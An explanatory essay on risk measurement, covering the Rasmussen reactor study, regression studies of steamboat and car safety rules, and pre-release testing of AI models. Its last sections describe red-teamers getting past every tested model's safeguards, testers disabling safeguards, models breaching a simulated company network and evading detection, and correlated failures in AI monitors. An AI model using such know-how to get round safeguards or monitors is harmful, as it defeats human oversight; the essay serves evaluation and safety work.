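### Why the AEC ordered a new study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, this time with probabilities. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. Saul Levine, an AEC official, managed it from day to day. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

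This commissioned investigation was less independent than the Franklin Institute's. The team reported directly to the AEC's commissioners rather than its regulators, but it did most of its work at AEC headquarters, and about ten members were AEC employees.

Wellock also shows that AEC leaders wanted reassuring results. The general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, an influential commissioner, resisted any calculation of deaths and said he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of even one life. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered an encouraging rough estimate based more on judgment than on analysis. The finished study was less convenient, which suggests that the method limited how far the sponsors' hopes could shape the result.

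### From a broken pipe to a probability

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, sets out the method in detail. The NRC had taken over the study that January, along with the rest of the AEC's regulatory work. The team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

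A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if cooling stops. The analysts began with an event that could lead to melting, such as a large pipe break, and drew an event tree of what might happen next. They listed the relevant systems in order: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. The tree splits at each system into one branch for success and one for failure, so four systems give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences. Removing the impossible ones, such as those in which emergency pumps run without power, cuts the number by about half.

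The analysts then needed the probability of each failure. Whole safety systems had rarely failed, so they used a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a system and works backwards to its possible causes. Safety equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current for its controls, so losing either disables it. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000. But the plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail. If those failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities instead of adding them.

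The team continued in this way down to individual relays, wires and gaskets. A typical fault tree contained about 300 basic causes of failure.

The team then needed failure rates for these parts. A few hundred years of combined reactor operation had not produced enough failures to estimate the rates, so the team also used records from coal and oil power stations, chemical plants and other industries. Many of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or more. The team therefore gave each rate a range and had a computer repeat the calculation with values drawn at random from these ranges, to see how much the result varied.

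People were often less reliable than the equipment. The analysts estimated that, in some circumstances, an operator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open a valve by hand, while the chance that a fault in the valve would keep it shut was 1 in 10,000. Maintenance also mattered, because a pump that is out of service for an hour a week is unavailable about 0.6 percent of the time, however well it is built.

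Finally, the analysts multiplied the probabilities along each sequence and added the effects of weather and population. For the deadliest accidents that begin with a small leak, the figures were roughly as follows:

0.001 (a leak in a given year) × 0.01 (a safety system fails) × 0.1 (the containment fails in a particularly bad way) × 0.1 (bad weather) × 0.01 (many people downwind) = 1 in a billion per year

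The last two figures came from weather records and the census. The tiny final number is less surprising than it looks, because the engineering of the safety system and the containment accounted for only a factor of 1,000.

### Two pumps and a shared mistake

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if one failure does not make another more likely. An invented example shows how much this matters.

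Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and either of two emergency pumps can then keep the fuel cool. Each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 1 of every 10,000 pipe breaks (0.01 × 0.01), so the fuel melts once in 10 million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a technician who makes the same mistake on each. Each pump still fails 1 percent of the time. But the shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.001, and separate failures add about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, nearly 11 times the earlier figure.

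| Emergency pumps | Chance that all fail when needed | Chance of melting per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Two, with a shared cause | About 1 in 925 | About 1 in 925,000 |
| Three, independent | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Three, with a shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |

If the pumps fail independently, a third one makes melting 100 times less likely, but with the shared cause it reduces the risk by only about 7 percent. Having different people maintain the two pumps might reduce the risk more than buying a third.

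Earlier experts had made large errors of this kind. In the debate over whether a reactor's emergency shutdown system might fail when needed, General Electric claimed the odds of failure were less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, despite the backups.

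Rasmussen's team searched for such connections and found an important one at Surry before any accident had revealed it. Two valves in a row kept the reactor's water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, out of an emergency cooling system built for 600. If one valve stuck open, nobody would know. If the other then ruptured, the water would burst the emergency system outside the containment building, causing a leak, disabling part of the cooling and opening a path for radioactivity to escape. The team estimated the odds of this happening at 4 in a million per year, and calculated that testing each valve monthly would cut them by a factor of about 20.

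In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The team estimated that fires like this might account for about 20 percent of the total risk of a core melt.

### The results and the Lewis review

The team estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. Experts had long thought of a core melt as a one-in-a-million event, and the team's estimate was 50 times higher. But the team found that most core melts would probably kill nobody outside the plant. The worst accident it calculated had odds of about one in a billion and would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards.

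The team's most useful finding was that leaks through holes half an inch to two inches wide were about seven times as likely to lead to a core melt at Surry as the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. This was mainly because small leaks were much more common.

The executive summary gave far more prominence to comparisons with other dangers. Its charts showed 100 reactors as about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to cause accidents with many deaths, and about as dangerous as meteors. The charts counted only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that an accident with odds of one in a million would also cause about 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand deaths in total.

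Representative Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts to review it. Their chairman was Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978.

The NRC summarised the findings in a policy statement that Stephen Lewis (1979), one of its lawyers, later sent to the parties in a licensing case. The reviewers praised event trees and fault trees as the best available tools, provided analysts had adequate data. But they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and thought it "greatly understated" the uncertainty. They blamed poor data, the difficulty of estimating failures with shared causes, and some questionable statistics. They also found that the study's authors had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of the draft,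 and that the executive summary described the report poorly.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. The distinction was sensible, because an analyst can be wrong about the total risk and still be right that small leaks matter more than large ones. Newspapers mostly missed it, and the Washington Post reported in its headline that the NRC had called the report unreliable.

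### Three Mile Island

An accident soon put the study to a severe test. On 28 March 1979, cooling-water pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work either, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Water escaped through the valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, though very little radiation reached the public.

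Rasmussen's team had identified this general kind of accident. A stuck-open relief valve is in effect a small leak, and the team had estimated that such valves failed to close about 1 time in 100. It had also emphasised human error and expected that a plant could often contain the effects of a damaged core.

But the team had not identified the sequence of events that occurred at Three Mile Island. The reactor there had a different design from Surry's, and the Surry analysis did not include operators misreading an instrument and switching off pumps they needed. It is easier to list the steps operators might forget than the harmful actions they might take for what seem like good reasons.

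The accident also gives a rough check on the estimate. American reactors had probably run for about 400 years in total by then. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2 percent. The estimate may therefore have been too low, although a single accident cannot establish this.

One reason the warning had not changed practice was the study itself, which stated that if the risks were as small as it had found, design changes "may not be necessary". People who believed the low estimate of total risk had little reason to act on the worrying details, and critics who distrusted the estimate had little reason to look for anything useful in the same report.

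The NRC's staff had also made limited use of the study. A survey in December 1978 found many documents that mentioned it but only a few licensing decisions in which it had played a substantive role. The Lewis review repeated the warning about small leaks and human error in September 1978, but the accident happened only six months later. Acting on the study might not have prevented the accident, since nobody had predicted the exact sequence, but better instruments and more attention to small leaks would have given the operators a better chance.

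### How regulators adopted the method

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expanded research into human error, fires and earthquakes. In February 1984 it issued for comment a draft report on how regulators could use probabilistic risk assessment. Industry used the method too, and by 1984 an industry programme had concluded that severe accidents were so unlikely, and their effects so limited, that new rules on them were unnecessary.

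The 1975 study identified a complete loss of alternating current as a serious danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants that used 15 more years of data and estimated that plants were somewhat safer than Rasmussen's team had found. A 1995 policy called for wider use of the method in all regulatory matters, and guides in 1998 and 2004 explained how to use it and how to judge the quality of an analysis.

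The NRC has kept its older requirements alongside the calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, argues that risk studies assume far fewer mistakes by workers than plants experience. A single cause can also still disable several safeguards at once. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, emergency power survived a huge earthquake, but the tsunami that followed disabled it, and three reactors melted down.

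### What the method would need for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment works best when analysts know a system's parts, have measured how often they fail and can put limits on the list of possible accidents. AI models do not meet these conditions well.

Rasmussen's team could divide a plant into pumps, valves and relays and say what each one did. Developers usually cannot do this with a model, so a fault tree may have to stop at "the model gives a harmful answer", with no smaller causes beneath it.

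Failure rates are also harder to obtain for AI models, because a new model may behave differently from the last one, whereas a pump in a reactor resembles a pump in a chemical plant. The 2026 chemistry test by Scale AI and the American centre produced something like a failure rate by measuring how often models answered potentially dangerous questions. But that rate applies to 600 chosen questions, and an analyst would still need to know how often people ask such questions and what they do with the answers.

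Listing the possible accidents may be the hardest problem. A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts, and fuel melts only if it produces more heat than the plant removes, so the nuclear analysts could work backwards from that one condition. AI has no single condition that every serious accident requires.

Even with this advantage, Rasmussen's team could not estimate the risk of sabotage, because it found no convincing way to calculate the probability of a deliberate attack. Many of the dangers that AI institutes study, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, also involve deliberate harm. An attacker blocked by one safeguard will look for another way in, so a fixed failure rate could be misleading.

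Event trees could help analysts examine the safeguards around a model, even without reliable probabilities. Suppose a company has a second AI model check an agent's actions before they take effect. If both models came from similar training, they might miss the same danger, just as two pumps can both fail because the same technician maintained them badly. An analyst who drew the tree would at least know to test whether the two models fail on the same cases.

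## Death statistics: whether the steamboat and car rules worked

The reactor analysts had to estimate deaths that had not happened, but steamboats and cars killed so many people that researchers could later count the deaths and ask whether safety rules had reduced them. To answer that, they also had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, which is much harder than counting.

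### Why deaths have to be measured per mile

In 1825 four steamboat boilers exploded on the rivers of the American West, killing 30 people. In 1860 six exploded, killing 111. But passengers and crew travelled about 55 times as many miles in 1860, so their risk of dying in an explosion for each mile travelled was about a fifteenth of the 1825 risk. The explosion and death totals are calculated from the rates and mileage that Langlois and colleagues give.

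A drop in deaths per mile after a law takes effect can also mislead if the rate was already falling. Suppose the rate falls by 10 percent every year, and a law that does nothing takes effect after the fifth year. The average rate over the next five years will be about 41 percent lower than over the first five, and an official comparing the two periods might credit the law. Researchers therefore have to estimate what the rate would have been without the law, usually by extending the earlier trend, and check whether the actual rate fell below that estimate.

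The table groups the yearly figures into periods before and after the two steamboat Acts. It leaves out 1838, the year the first Act passed, and 1830, whose printed mileage repeats the figures for 1828.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 0.038 | 0.196 |
| 1831–37 | 49 | 453 | 0.020 | 0.189 |
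| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 0.002 | 0.028 |

Explosions per mile halved after the 1838 Act. But they had also fallen by nearly half before it, when there was no federal law on boilers, so the Act may have had little to do with the later fall. The drop after 1852 is stronger evidence that the rules worked, because the total number of explosions fell by about half even though people were travelling much more.

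### Testing the 1838 and 1852 Acts

Langlois and colleagues, in their 1994 draft, tried to separate the effect of each Act from the trend. One of them, David Denault, had checked newspaper and government reports of explosions against shipping directories, and had updated other economists' estimates of mileage. The three then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. Their main equation for the years 1825 to 1860 was

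ln(explosions per million person-miles) = −18.857 − 0.176 × time + 1.747 × ln(age of fleet) + 4.129 × ln(people carried) − 1.049 × (1852 Act)

where ln is the natural logarithm and time is in years. The last term is a switch, set to 0 up to 1852 and to 1 from 1853 onwards. Its coefficient, −1.049, is the estimated effect of the 1852 Act. Because the equation predicts a logarithm, the reader has to convert this number: e to the power −1.049 is 0.35. Explosions per mile were therefore about 65 percent lower than the equation would otherwise predict.

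The estimate is not very precise, since the reported margin of error implies a range of roughly 34 to 81 percent. The same equation applied to deaths gives a larger reduction, about 83 percent, but fits the data much less well because a single explosion on a crowded boat can account for most of a year's deaths.

Langlois and colleagues tried a similar switch for the 1838 Act and never found a significant effect. They do not print the result, so readers cannot tell whether the estimate was close to zero or just too imprecise to be significant. Still, inspections under that law were so weak that a large effect would be surprising.

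The economists also projected the pre-1852 pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the second Act. Their projection for 1853 was 0.00950 explosions per million person-miles, and the actual figure was 0.00218. Multiplying their projections by the miles travelled gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. If the other 84 had occurred and been as deadly as those 47, they would have killed about 1,000 people.

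### How strong the steamboat evidence is

There are only eight years of data after the Act, so a few lucky years could make a large difference. Langlois and colleagues checked their result by pretending that the law had started in other years. They found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850 but did find one for 1854 and 1856, though the evidence was weaker than for the real date. This is about what one would expect if something changed around 1853, because the later dates still separate mostly dangerous years from mostly safer ones.

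They also ran a Chow test, which asks whether one equation can describe the whole period or whether the years before and after the Act need separate equations. The test compares the errors left over in each case. The single equation leaves a total squared error of 7.936, while the two separate ones leave 4.61 and 0.50. The statistic should therefore be

F = [(7.936 − (4.61 + 0.50)) ÷ 4] ÷ [(4.61 + 0.50) ÷ 28] ≈ 3.9

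The draft gives 5.31, apparently because its printed formula subtracts 0.50 from 4.61 instead of adding it. The corrected figure is above the threshold of 2.71, so the conclusion still holds. But the four numbers in the equation for the later period are estimated from only nine years of data, which is very little.

Measuring explosions per person-mile could also have distorted the result, because that rate falls when boats carry more people per trip, even if the boilers are no safer. Boats did become more crowded over this period. One way to check is to divide explosions by the tonnage of the fleet instead. This gives about 1.0 explosion a year for every 10,000 tons of shipping in 1839–45, 0.95 in 1846–52 and 0.3 in 1853–60.

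By this measure, boilers hardly became safer in the 14 years before the 1852 Act, then became much safer very quickly. Deaths per person-mile even rose in the later 1840s. Langlois and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the early progress came before 1840 and that progress had nearly stalled by the time Congress acted, although they describe a system that was "steadily increasing boiler safety". That makes the case for the Act stronger than they claim.

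However, other changes happened at about the same time. Besides the new water pumps and glass gauges, makers were replacing cast iron with wrought iron in boiler ends. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that owners supervised their crews better because fewer boats belonged to large groups of partners. That explanation is less convincing, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 to 32 percent in the 1830s, when explosions per mile were falling fast.

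The gap between the projected and actual explosion rates also narrowed, from 77 percent of the projection in 1853 to 42 percent in 1860. The law may have brought forward some improvements that boat owners would eventually have made, or the projection may have become too optimistic as it extended further beyond the data.

Even if the Act caused the whole drop, the regression cannot show which part of the Act worked. Bernhardt describes how the Act changed the engineers, the equipment and the inspectors all at once, and the regression measures their combined effect with a single "after 1852" variable. It therefore cannot confirm Langlois and colleagues' view that the hydrostatic tests deserve most of the credit.

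### Estimating lives saved by car standards

Cars also became safer for decades before the federal government regulated their design. Langlois and colleagues reproduce National Safety Council figures showing that deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18.2 in the mid-1920s to 5.5 in 1967, the year before the first federal standards took effect. *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10. These figures come from different agencies, but they imply a decline of just under 3 percent a year both before and after the standards.

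The long-run trend cannot show whether the standards worked. The earlier decline in the death rate might have continued without them, but whatever caused it may have been losing its effect, and the rate was rising in the early 1960s.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore does not rely on it. Its analysts estimate the effect of each safety feature separately, usually by comparing deaths in cars built just before and just after a model received the feature. By 2015 the agency had published 82 such evaluations. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) combined these evaluations with records of fatal crashes to estimate how many more people would have died without the features.

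Kahane explains the method with an example of 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that collapse on impact would cut these deaths by 12.1 percent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if the drivers wore them, would cut the remaining deaths by 42 percent, to 510. Air bags would cut those by 25.3 percent, to 381. Together, the three features would save 619 lives.

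Kahane's model runs this calculation backwards. It starts with the deaths police recorded, say 381 belted drivers in modern cars, and removes the effect of one safety feature at a time until it reaches the 1,000 deaths that would have occurred in 1960 cars. Removing the features in a different order would change how many lives are attributed to each one, but not the total.

By this method, vehicle safety features saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent over those years. In the model, vehicle improvements and greater use of seat belts cut the risk by 56 percent, and everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving and faster medical care, cut it by 57 percent. Together, these reductions left 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19 percent, of the original rate.

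The timing also makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable. "Everything else" improved most between 1965 and 1975, as the large generation born after the Second World War grew out of its most dangerous driving years and new Interstate highways opened. The first federal standards arrived in the middle of that decade, but by 1975 vehicle improvements had prevented only about 9 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have happened, partly because many older cars were still on the road.

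The largest jump in lives saved came much later, from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988. This was mainly because states had begun to require people to wear the seat belts that had been in their cars for years, and had little to do with new equipment.

### How much credit the standards deserve

Carmakers installed some safety features before any rule required them, so regulation accounts for only some of the lives that safer cars saved. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that safety features saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019, and attributes 552,174 of these, or 64 percent, to the federal standards.

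To make this split, they looked at what share of new vehicles already had a feature when NHTSA formally proposed requiring it. If the share was 30 percent, they would count installations in 30 percent of each later year's new vehicles as voluntary and credit the standard with the rest, which would reach 70 percent of new vehicles once all of them had the feature.

This rule is clear, but it assumes that carmakers would never have gone beyond 30 percent on their own. If buyers had come to want the feature, the estimate gives the standard too much credit. It may give too little if companies installed the feature early because they expected the standard. Simons and colleagues note that they may also have undercounted because they treated early equipment as equally good, when some of it might not have met the final standard.

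NHTSA's publicity piece *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing all 860,000 deaths, a less careful claim than the agency's analysts make.

### Peltzman's argument that safer cars led to riskier driving

Economists have a more basic objection to lives-saved estimates, which is that drivers may behave differently in a safer car. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that regulation had encouraged drivers to take more risks by making accidents less harmful to them. A driver who feels better protected might go a little faster to save time. The people inside the car could still be safer overall, but pedestrians would be in more danger, since a padded dashboard doesn't protect them.

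Engineering studies at the time implied that highway deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the required devices. Drivers could have cancelled that benefit by having 20 percent more crashes of the same severity. Peltzman used deaths in earlier years and economic and other factors to predict the death rate without regulation, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant could not find any benefit. Based on his figures, regulation appeared to have saved some people inside cars but increased pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents.

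The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes Peltzman's most confident conclusion, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He was more cautious about the reason, and in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* he called the evidence "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

If Peltzman was right about drivers, Kahane's method has a serious weakness. Suppose the safety features made the 1,000 drivers in the example drive more aggressively and have 10 percent more crashes. Deaths would rise from 381 to 419, so the features would have saved 581 lives. But the model scales up from recorded deaths, so the extra crashes would raise its estimate of lives saved from 619 to 681.

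Peltzman's method was also weak because he was looking for a small effect while much else was changing. Kahane's figures imply that deaths among people in cars and light trucks would have been only about 8 percent higher in 1974 without the safety features, much less than the 20 percent that engineers had suggested. A model of national death rates could easily miss a benefit of that size when millions of inexperienced young people had just started to drive.

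In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected that Peltzman had lumped different kinds of deaths together and used poor proxies for some of the factors he wanted to measure. For instance, if more people take up motorcycling, more riders will die even if car drivers behave as before. When Robertson modeled cars and motorcycles separately, the results indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars, and no effect on pedestrian deaths.

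More detailed data also suggested a benefit. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, taking account of each vehicle's type and age. Cars built to the federal standards had fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. The study estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives. Kahane's later figures for those four years total only about 14,000, so supporters of regulation may have overestimated its benefits too.

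Other economists ran analyses similar to Peltzman's. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took more risks in safer cars, but that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" this effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with better data and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed the research and noted that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour, although these tests used national or state totals rather than data on individual drivers.

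The clearest support for a complete offset comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers are paid to turn any extra safety into speed. Someone driving to work has less reason to do so, and may not even know that their car has a collapsible steering column.

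The dispute about method continues. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that researchers cannot learn the full effect of a safety feature from crash records, because they leave out everyone who avoided a crash. One common technique compares a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car. This can show how well a belt protects someone in a crash, but not whether wearing it made the driver more likely to crash.

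They are right about this limit, but they go too far in dismissing crash-based research as unhelpful for policy. An engineer choosing between two steering columns mainly needs to know which is less likely to kill the driver in a crash. The limit matters more when a government claims a whole set of rules has saved a particular number of lives. Drivers have probably given up some of the benefit of safer cars by taking more risks. But little evidence supports Peltzman's original claim that they gave up all of it.

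### Why the research behind the rules is harder to credit

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have improved boiler safety more than federal rules did. The regression does not test this because it contains no measure of research.

The closest available test looks for effects from imaginary laws in 1848 and 1850, the years before and after the boiler findings were widely printed. Neither had a significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the findings made steamboats safer, because engineers would have learned from them gradually. Any improvement would be hard to separate from the general trend, which also reflected better pumps, better iron and more experienced crews. The research can't explain the whole trend, since explosions per mile had already fallen a long way by the time the Franklin Institute published its report. Some of its influence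 may also be included in the effect of the 1852 Act, parts of which fit the Institute's findings.

The car estimates also don't isolate the effect of research. Simons and colleagues divide the lives saved between voluntary action and federal standards, but research can lead to either. Cornell's work on car doors, for instance, led first to voluntary changes and later supported a federal standard.

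The value of research is easier to trace through a single change, such as the new door locks, than through national death rates. Manufacturers improved door locks further in the 1960s, and Kahane estimates that those improvements saved 1,127 lives in 2012. Researchers can check each step from Cornell's crash records to the new locks and Garrett's evaluation of them. They cannot do this for the boiler experiments, because nobody recorded which boats had engineers who had read the report.

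## Tests of AI models before release

Researchers could judge the steamboat and car rules by counting deaths, because people had been using the technology for years. When an institute tests an AI model before release, hardly anyone outside the company has used it. The testers have to invent situations in which the model might do harm and see what it does, so the result depends heavily on which situations they think of.

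### How an institute tests a model

Testers start by choosing a risk, such as a model helping a criminal break into a company's network. According to the AI Security Institute, France's AI evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to first identify the decision the result will inform and what result would change that decision.

The testers then build tasks that represent the risk. A common cybersecurity task is "capture the flag", in which testers hide a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to find it. A cyber range is a whole simulated network that the model has to work through in many steps. In both cases a computer can check whether the model succeeded.

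Next, the testers connect the model to tools, usually through software that lets it run commands and read the results. They also limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model can read and write. With poor tools or a low token limit, a model may fail at something it could otherwise do.

A model's output is partly random, so testers run each task several times. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is

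1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because a criminal who can try repeatedly needs only one success. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

A small number of runs can also mislead. In one of UK AISI's earlier ranges, The Last Ones, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would have about an 18 percent chance of doing at least this much better (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The newer version was probably better, because it also completed a second range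 that no earlier model had passed.

Scoring is simple when the model either finds the flag or does not. Judging whether an agent helped with a fraud is harder, and testers may leave that to people or to a second AI model. The testers must then decide what the score implies, and they have no agreed rule for this.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Companies release their models with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Testers measuring the most a model can do often switch these safeguards off, because a model that refuses to attack a network gets the same score as one that can't. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as standard practice for cybersecurity tests.

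The results of testing a model without safeguards matter even if the public never gets that version. Some customers get a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, for example, describes one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Safeguards can also fail, much as a boiler's safety valve can stick. The results matter more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot watch how people use them or add a filter later.

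Safeguards need a separate test, in which UK AISI's researchers try to get past them and record how long it takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 advanced systems. It found that the time researchers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

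### The Zero Energy cyber range

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

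In The Last Ones, the testers deliberately left a weak route into a poorly defended network. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so a model that got through had found a weakness the designers did not know about. UK AISI tested three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
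|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months UK AISI had spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to pass a test with the time to build one. Nobody has published how long a team of human attackers would take.

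Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, as UK AISI acknowledges.

UK AISI also reported that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. This is worrying because fixing known weaknesses protects a company against known techniques, but less so against an attacker that can find new weaknesses.

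The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether the models could have avoided being caught. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported that the model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A live security team might therefore have stopped some of the successful runs. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

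UK AISI also made a mistake in the set-up, which gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than the testers had intended. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold. The result therefore shows that the models could take over a well-defended network from inside, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. The finding is still important because real intruders often do get a foothold, for instance by tricking an employee. The mistake affects the comparison between models less, since GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and failed. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

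UK AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right about the models' ability, because they may be able to do more than this range required. But it would be too strong as a forecast of how often they would succeed against a real company, because live defenders and working safeguards could both lower the success rate.

UK AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took four days and ended on 13 November, as Constantin reports, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter cyber safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The public learned of UK AISI's results two weeks later, so although the test came before release, outsiders could not use it to argue about whether the release should go ahead.

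### Biology and behaviour

Cyber tests are unusual because the model can carry out the whole harmful act inside a computer. In biology, testers can measure what a model knows, but most of the danger lies in what a person could then do in a laboratory. According to a summary by techUK, a British technology trade association, UK AISI found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology well exceeds that of people with doctorates, and that agents with tools such as web search have become increasingly useful for parts of biological design.

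A model may score highly on expert questions and still not enable a beginner to make anything dangerous, because the work may depend on manual skill, equipment or materials that no answer can supply. A more direct test would be to give one group the model and a similar group only ordinary sources, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. This is slower and more expensive than asking the model questions, but it measures how much the model helps.

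Anthropic's September system card shows how much judgement these tests involve. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic calls these two levels CB-1 and CB-2. The distinction is sensible, but the levels describe what a person could achieve in the world, and a company cannot determine from any single score which level its model has reached.

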